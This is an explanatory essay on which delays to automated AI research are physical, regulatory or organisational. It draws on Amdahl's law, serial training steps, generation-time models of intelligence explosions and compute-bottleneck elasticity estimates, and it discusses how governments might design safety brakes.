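# Which delays on automated research are physical and which are policy choices

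## How to tell a physical limit from a rule

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the thinking, coding and planning that people used to do. It has gone furthest inside the companies that build AI, where most of the work happens on computers and the staff know their own models well. But an AI system that writes a program in minutes cannot make a cell culture grow faster or run an experiment on chips that don't exist yet. Friction is anything that makes a research cycle take longer than the thinking in it. Some friction comes from physics and biology, some from laws and permits, and some from the habits of the organisation doing the work. People who want faster cures need to distinguish these sources because they can remove only some of the friction. Governments that may want to slow a dangerous line of research need to do the same, because a legislature can impose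 a waiting period but cannot change how fast cells grow.

### How far automation has come

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research roughly into two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix what breaks. AI has taken over the engineering first. The paper reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, where some experts expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation and others expected an early plateau.

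The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the essay's opening gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Favaro and Clark call this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

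Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. People still pick the problems, and the ability to choose what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong direction, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

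A colleague normally reads each change before it enters a shared codebase, and by June this human review had become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that automated tests backed up too, as the company's testing jobs multiplied 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the test-selection system three times before they found a lasting fix. By August, AI agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for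 a person to respond.

That last number doesn't by itself show that research was delayed, because an idle agent holds up research only if somebody needed its result sooner. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### Amdahl's law

Favaro and Clark explain the review queue with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

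Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would still take 20. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, the project becomes about 3.6 times faster, and with the same *p* the speedup cannot exceed 5, however large *s* is.

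Suppose a law requires a 30-day pause before the project may finish. The original project grows from 100 days to 130, an increase of 30%. The accelerated one grows from 28 days to 58, slightly more than double. With infinitely fast thinking, the project grows from 20 days to 50. The same pause takes up a larger share of the schedule as the research speeds up, and it can become the largest item even if everyone once regarded it as a formality.

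The 30-day legal pause adds its full length only if it is serial time, meaning time taken by steps that must wait for earlier steps. If the pause may run alongside the 20 days of waiting, it adds 10 days to either version of the project. This arithmetic also depends on the 20 days being fixed, but a cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments.

### Three kinds of delay

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, by looking for whatever becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. The essay offers five candidates. The outside world moves at its own speed, which limits how fast anyone can work with cells, animals and hardware. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists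 have plenty of ideas but too few collisions to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials or people's reluctance to change their habits, hold back things that would work. Physical laws set absolute bounds.

Amodei's list sorts obstacles by why intelligence fails to overcome them. But a government needs to know who could remove them, and two thought experiments are enough to determine that.

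Two imagined changes, made in order, separate the kinds of delay in a research step. The first removes every law, permit and official procedure that applies to the step. Any time this saves is policy delay. The second gives the organisation unlimited money, so that it can hire anyone, buy its way to the front of every supplier's queue and reorganise its work as it likes. Any further time saved is organisational delay, which comes from scarce skills, queues, working practices or internal review, and which neither physics nor law requires. The time still left is the physical floor, the shortest that the step could take with present technology.

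The two experiments have to be done together because delays overlap. If a firm waits twelve months for a permit and the same twelve months for a machine, repealing the permit requirement alone saves no time. Anyone who looked only at the calendar after the repeal would wrongly conclude that the permit had never mattered, when the repeal would save time as soon as the supplier could deliver the machine faster.

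Human code review is an organisational delay, because a person's reading speed holds up the work only when the company wants a person to read the code. It feels like a biological limit because people read slowly; even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. By October, Anthropic was already shortening the delay. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that once automated reviewers covered most changes in depth, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to aim for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

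The staff study is mildly reassuring about the safety of lighter review. It found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed code written by agents and code written by people, although counting reversals would miss flaws that nobody noticed. For a government, how quickly the delay began to shrink matters more. An organisational delay lasts only as long as the organisation tolerates it, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies, even those that dislike the consequences, to automate their work as fast as they can.

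### Why a floor is not a law of nature

A floor is defined "with present technology", so it can drop as technology improves. Animal experiments take months and human ones often take years, and no amount of money changes that today. But Amodei notes that constraints that are hard in the short run may loosen later. If researchers find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, they will no longer have to wait for the animals to age, and the floor for gaining that knowledge will drop from months to perhaps weeks.

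People disagree about how far floors in general might drop. Amodei expects intelligence to get around the other factors gradually, but never to eliminate them completely. One reader in the online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI would apply many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This is a fair objection to calling any floor permanent, but it isn't a reason to expect a particular floor to fall by a particular date.

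The limits of current technology can be far from the limits set by physics, as computing shows. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The limit permits about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each arithmetic operation takes ten erasures, a perfect conventional chip could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement, of which perhaps 200-fold is within reach of current chip designs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the paper a rough note. It sets aside human constraints and estimates how far progress could go, but not how long it would take.

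### Three feedback loops and their lags

Their work is useful for timing because it divides AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to make better AI, without new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

Each loop has a built-in delay before an improvement leads to better AI, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates these delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months. This is the main delay in the software loop and a large part of generation time, the time from one AI model to the successor it helps build. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. For a better chip design, factories must adopt it and then produce a useful number of chips, which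 takes many months. A new factory takes years. The estimates are based on how long these steps took in practice, so they may include permits and queues as well as physical limits. Forethought expects that AI could shorten them.

Differences in the length of delays matter most if the software loop can accelerate without new hardware. It would do so if each doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of software performance. Forethought estimates 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of acceleration at about even, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. If the number is above one, a company could make a lot of progress on chips it already owns, and the years needed to build a factory would not protect anyone. If it is below one, progress would eventually have to wait for new hardware.

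### Five tests for a safety brake

A safety brake is a delay that a government adds or lengthens on purpose to slow a dangerous development. Five questions help to decide whether a given delay would slow that development with acceptable downsides. The example here is an imaginary law that requires a person to read every change to the code an AI company uses in its research.

1. Does the delay reach the step that limits dangerous research? By Amdahl's law, slowing a step that nobody is waiting for achieves very little. The reading law would have done well here in June 2026, when human review was a bottleneck at Anthropic. A freeze on new chip factories would not have touched the software loop at all.

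2. How soon does it take effect? A company would feel the reading law on its first day in force. The factory freeze would start to bite years later, when the missing chips would have come off the line.

3. How easily can a developer evade it? A tired reviewer can approve a thousand lines without reading them, and a company can move the work to a country that has no such law.

4. Can anyone check compliance? Records would show that an employee approved a change and reveal almost nothing about whether that employee understood it. Other brakes have worse problems, since training runs, as Anthropic remarks, are far easier to hide than missile silos.

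5. What benefits does it delay? In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousand times rarer, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If the reading law covered shared code of that kind, the repairs would have joined the same queue as the dangerous research.

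## Experiments and training runs that must happen in sequence

Once AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, running the experiment takes most of the time. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't always finish a single one sooner, because much of an AI experiment consists of steps that must run one after another.

### Steps that wait for earlier steps

A language model learns by repeating the same step. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, work out how to adjust its billions of internal numbers, and adjust them. The next step starts from the adjusted numbers, so nobody can compute step 500 before step 499.

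Adding chips can shorten a training run in two ways, and both have limits. The chips can split the work of a single step, so each step takes less time. But they must exchange results before the next step begins, and as each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks, the exchange takes up more of the time. The chips can also process a larger batch, so the run needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the extra text adds little that the rest of the batch doesn't already provide, and the number of steps stops falling.

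A 90-day training run with a million steps takes about 7.8 seconds per step. If extra chips cut each step to two seconds, the run takes 23 days. If the chips and the links between them cannot complete a step in under one second, the run takes at least 11.6 days, even for a company with ten times the money. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives other examples of inherently serial problems, such as predicting a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each new pattern follows from the last. Amdahl's law limits how much extra hardware can speed up all of them.

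Figures for how many training runs a data centre can do are easy to misread, because a site that can do many runs at once can't necessarily finish one run proportionally faster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, and the Atlanta site could do about 70 such runs in that time. But it could train one GPT-4 in 31 hours only if a single run could be divided across every chip with no loss. Seventy simultaneous runs are much more useful for testing seventy independent ideas than for testing ideas that each depend on how the previous one turned out.

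Developers now also test and train models on tasks that last for days, and they can't fully score an attempt until it finishes. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked autonomously on a community contest to train a small language model efficiently. The best model, Claude Fable 5, had closed about 40% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours and 82% after 8.7 days. A hundred copies running for one day might not have got as far, because an agent can build on its own earlier attempts.

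Training has the same delay when a model learns from long tasks. If each attempt takes a day and the model needs fifty rounds of practice and correction, the rounds take fifty days, no matter how many copies attempt the tasks in each round. Developers can shorten this by updating the model while slow attempts are still running, but then the model learns partly from attempts made by an outdated version of itself.

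### Run lengths and release dates in 2026

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The figure comes from a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Using 38 leading language models, Epoch AI estimated that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

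Competition limits this growth. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that a developer who starts early is stuck with the chips and methods of that day, and a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake. If the effective computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *T* years that must finish on a given date achieves an amount of training proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected leading runs to reach that length around 2027.

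The 8.6-month limit is not a physical threshold, and it gets shorter when progress speeds up. If algorithmic progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the same formula would give a limit of about a month.

New models appear far more often than this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was presenting GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's own figures, dates three unreleased Anthropic models to August, September and November. But training runs can overlap, and a new model may be an old one with further training, so these intervals of one or two months are not generation times.

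Leading runs may also be smaller than outsiders assume. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That ceiling is about five times common estimates for GPT-4. At Lee's rate, the Atlanta site can do that much computing in a week. If a company spent three months on such a run, it would either be using a small share of its chips or be unable to split the work efficiently across more of them.

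### How far research can divide

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) extends the argument from single experiments to research as a whole. Suppose the engineers at a robot factory want to double its productivity. The factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team. The engineers have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the technology for dividing it up and combining the results.

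The growth models that economists usually apply to automated research don't account for experiments and training runs that must happen in sequence. They allow for some waste when researchers work simultaneously, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them.

Trammell sees two obstacles to dividing AI research among ever more researchers. The first is the time experiments need for steps that must happen in sequence, which Trammell calls their serial depth. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating plans and learn from each other's results. Automated researchers should coordinate more easily than people, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of education. But the copies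 also share the model's biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A company also cannot avoid working in sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

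The pace of progress after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it doesn't limit progress, which accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

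Nobody knows which of these describes AI research, and Trammell proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then check how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The experiment has to separate the limits of teamwork from the effect of ideas getting harder to find as a field advances. The academic paper behind Trammell's article suggests a second test, using the history of NanoGPT training. People could have found past improvements all at the same time if the improvements work independently of each other, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

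Prime Intellect's contest used nearly the same problem but compared models rather than team sizes. In a similar earlier experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, sometimes kept adjusting the same settings for hours, and a thousand agents with that habit would soon duplicate each other's work.

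### Why generation time matters

Trammell's argument concerns how much research fits into a given period. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord looks at how many times the results can feed back into the research. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.

Many models of automated AI research use the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* measures the capability of AI and *r* governs how strongly capability feeds into further progress. If *r* is greater than one, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. But in this equation every improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas a better training method gives researchers a more capable AI to work with only after someone has used the method to train one.

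Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a staircase, in which generation *n* takes a time *T*ₙ. A singularity then requires that the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … be finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and that *A* grow without limit over those generations. If generation times shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite, there is no singularity, however large the gain per generation.

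If each generation takes 90 days, ten generations take 900 days, a hundred take 9,000, and infinitely many would never be finished. If instead the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total, 90 + 45 + 22.5 + …, stays under 180 days however many generations there are. That schedule soon becomes impossible, because developers would have to design, train and test the tenth generation in about four hours and the twentieth in about 15 seconds.

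Generation times that shrink towards zero don't produce a singularity if they shrink too slowly. If generation *n* takes 90/*n* days, the generations last 90, 45, 30, 22.5 days and so on, but their total grows without limit. A minimum generation time also rules out a singularity. If generation times start at 90 days and halve until they reach a minimum of ten, the first ten generations take about 229 days and every further ten take another 100.

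Ord's result still allows extremely fast progress. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, ten 90-day generations produce a 1,024-fold gain. If each is ten times as capable, four generations, or about a year, produce a 10,000-fold gain. The gain per generation can also grow, so that progress outpaces every exponential curve while remaining finite. Ord considers this the default form of very fast growth once the model includes generation time. Even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of human-paced progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

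Ord acknowledges that hardly anyone in the field expects progress to become literally infinite, so the theorem is most useful for drawing attention to the floor on generation times. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation times fell from human speeds towards machine speeds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until something else limited it.

Published data do not yet show where AI companies are on this path. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own codebase. A standard measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But a yearly rate depends on both the size of each improvement and the time between improvements. Ord suggests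 requiring the leading developers to report their generation times for initial training and for the later training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

### Ways round retraining

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. They were responding to the objection that AI-driven progress in AI might never accelerate very far if every new generation must spend months in training.

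One of their replies is that developers can improve a model after its main training by fine-tuning it, writing better instructions for it, or improving its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or divides a job among several copies. They might also find new ways to modify parts of an existing model. Some of these changes take seconds to make. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the model inside them stays the same, because each loop covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Fine-tuning on long tasks also means waiting again for each attempt to finish. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much such methods can improve a model.

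Eth and Davidson's other main reply is that training runs can get shorter. If researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Gains of this size do occur. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched a leading Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less computing. Magic then used ten times more computing to train a better model. For years, developers across the industry could have had shorter runs but chose more capable models instead. The typical leading run grew longer even as algorithms became about three times more efficient each year.

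Davidson gives a rough estimate of the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the central estimate, after AI takes over all the research, software must double in performance about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers use one doubling to halve the length of the training run. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

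That estimate assumes runs have already been getting shorter as research sped up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much greater. Davidson also simulated this case. The table gives the months from full automation until capability in the simulation reaches infinity, which stands for whatever real limit would come first.

| Software doublings before the pace of progress doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
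|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A first run of 100 days makes the process more than three times as long. The simulation may still overestimate the speed, because it retrains the AI continually and sets no minimum time for a generation. By Ord's theorem, any such minimum would remove the infinity, although capability could still become very large.

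Davidson also assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips, and notes that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. An efficiency gain that lets a model learn from less text can shorten a training run by reducing the number of steps. One that reduces the computation in each step shortens the run only until each step takes the minimum time that the chips and the links between them allow.

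Chan and colleagues' forecast of software progress leaves out training time, but its figures show when training time would start to matter. In the forecast, software performance takes 4.5 months to double at first, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. At that rate, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Several rounds of improvements would then accumulate while a single model trained. Some, such as cheaper ways to run existing models, would help immediately. The rest could not speed up further research until the next model was ready.

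### How much of the delay is physical

Repealing every AI law would save almost none of this time. The major AI laws set no minimum length for an experiment or a training run. The existing reporting rules that Chan and colleagues discuss, such as those in California and New York, require disclosures, but a company can usually prepare these while the chips are running. Some people now propose waiting periods between models, which would add new delays.

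Unlimited money would save a lot of time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that in 2025, a run of 10²⁷ calculations would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. A company in that position has to choose between finishing one run early and keeping the rest of its research going. With unlimited money it could do both, so the time it loses is organisational delay, as is the time it adds by choosing a longer run to get a more capable model.

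The physical minimum is the time needed for the remaining steps, each made as short as possible, plus the time agents need to finish long tasks. For a run of 10²⁶ calculations, this is probably days or weeks, because a large site can supply the computing in about a week and the example of a million one-second steps takes 11.6 days. If so, most of the time taken by a three-month run of that size would have organisational causes. This is an inference from rough figures, though, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long runs slow progress. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report this.

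If the inference is right, a government shouldn't count on training runs continuing to take three months. Eth and Davidson expect companies to choose much shorter runs during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date soon after it was finished.

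## The stock of chips available for experiments

A company's chips limit how many experiments it can run at once, however short each one becomes. If AI agents come up with a thousand times as many ideas as today's staff, and the company has no more chips than before, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested. Extra chips would clear this backlog, but they can't remove the serial time within a single training run.

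One reply is that clever researchers waste fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives a sceptic's answer, which is that planning can improve only up to a limit, while each new discovery takes more experiments than the last because researchers make the easy ones first. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down no matter how many AI researchers the company ran. Davidson considers this one of the strongest objections to the idea that the software feedback loop could keep accelerating by itself, but sees a good chance that it applies only in the late stages.

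### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Applied to AI research, it is:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour by people or AI systems. Setting *K* and *L* to 1 today makes *Y* a multiple of the present pace. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

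The ceiling is the value *Y* approaches as *L* grows while *K* stays at 1. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero. With ρ = −0.2, for example, it is 0.25 when *L* is a thousand and 0.06 when *L* is a million. As the labour term shrinks, *Y* approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of AI researchers, however clever, could then make progress at most 32 times faster until someone installed more chips.

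The table gives the pace of progress for several values of ρ, with equal weights and today's chips.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no ceiling |

According to Davidson, estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling roughly between 2 and 100. Epoch AI had illustrated the objection with a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Davidson translates into a ceiling of about six. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight α, which gets less attention. With a ρ of −0.2, raising compute's weight from half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

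### Estimating the elasticity from company budgets

Data from washing-machine factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the date ranges they list add up to 25. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and experiment compute that yields the research it wants. Under that assumption, σ is the slope of the straight line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the larger σ must be.

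The slope came out at 2.58. At that value, chips and labour replace each other easily and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Researchers may need experiments that large because a test on a small model may reveal little about a big one. The number is the company's experiment compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. A company that can learn what it needs at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full run. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. For any σ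 below one, the feedback loop could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while leading models come to need a hundred times as many calculations. An experiment at 1% of full size would then cost ten times as much as before. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they needed raw compute, they were switching to an input that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace staff. If they needed large experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

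The data are too weak to settle which account is right. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This means the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI describes what seem to be the figures behind that ratio, $3 billion to train models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and finds it unclear what they cover.

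Denain and Wu (2026) later produced better numbers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training budget for compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. So OpenAI spent roughly nine dollars on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models for every dollar on final runs. An error of the same size in every year would move Whitfill and Wu's whole line up or down without changing its slope, but a ratio that varied between companies or years would distort the slope.

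The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. Using only data from 2020 on lowers the 2.58 estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one again implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be above 300, which leaves room for enormous acceleration.

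### The case for a higher ceiling

Davidson's note for Forethought, published a few months before these estimates, gives several reasons to distrust figures borrowed from other industries. Economists usually observe cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by many powers of ten. Their figures also measure the effect of having more workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster.

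Capital and labour also replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that use more of what they have plenty of. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

The most direct objection to Whitfill and Wu's results concerns what *K* should measure. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows. A sceptic can reply that the leading models also become more capable, and that only experiments near their size are useful. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is hard to reconcile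 with a σ of zero, because then no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. It is compatible with a milder constraint, since the number of researchers grew a lot in the same period.

Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because with abundant labour, AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software involved. Davidson therefore concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This range is based on a judgement about the ceiling rather than a measurement, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

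Davidson argues that the exact value within that range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests it matters somewhat sooner, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times faster at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2. Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 or more in under a year.

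### Whether big advances need big experiments

If small experiments can reveal big advances, a limited stock of chips will slow research less. Josephson (2025) reviewed the history of language models with a team at the University of Chicago and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Epoch AI newsletter).

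The team added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured how much compute each one saved. Three that work at every scale together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a factor of 10 to 50 in large models. Josephson estimates that advances like this, whose benefit depends on scale, account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Researchers who test only small models can overlook them. In 2019, researchers tried multi-query attention, which saves memory, mostly on models too small to run short of it, and its value became clear only as models grew.

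This is weak evidence for a general rule. Nearly all the large gains came from the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% is based on close to a single case. The team relied on published work for the behaviour of large models. It also left out fine-tuning and other training after the initial stage, where developers often run many experiments on smaller models.

Josephson also accepts part of Davidson's argument. Leading companies can probably identify scale-dependent advances with mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips, without constantly needing full-scale runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and devoted about half its compute that year to research and training. Half of those chips could run about 1,700 experiments at once if each experiment used 500.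 Such a company can test a very wide range of ideas, but agents that produced millions of ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

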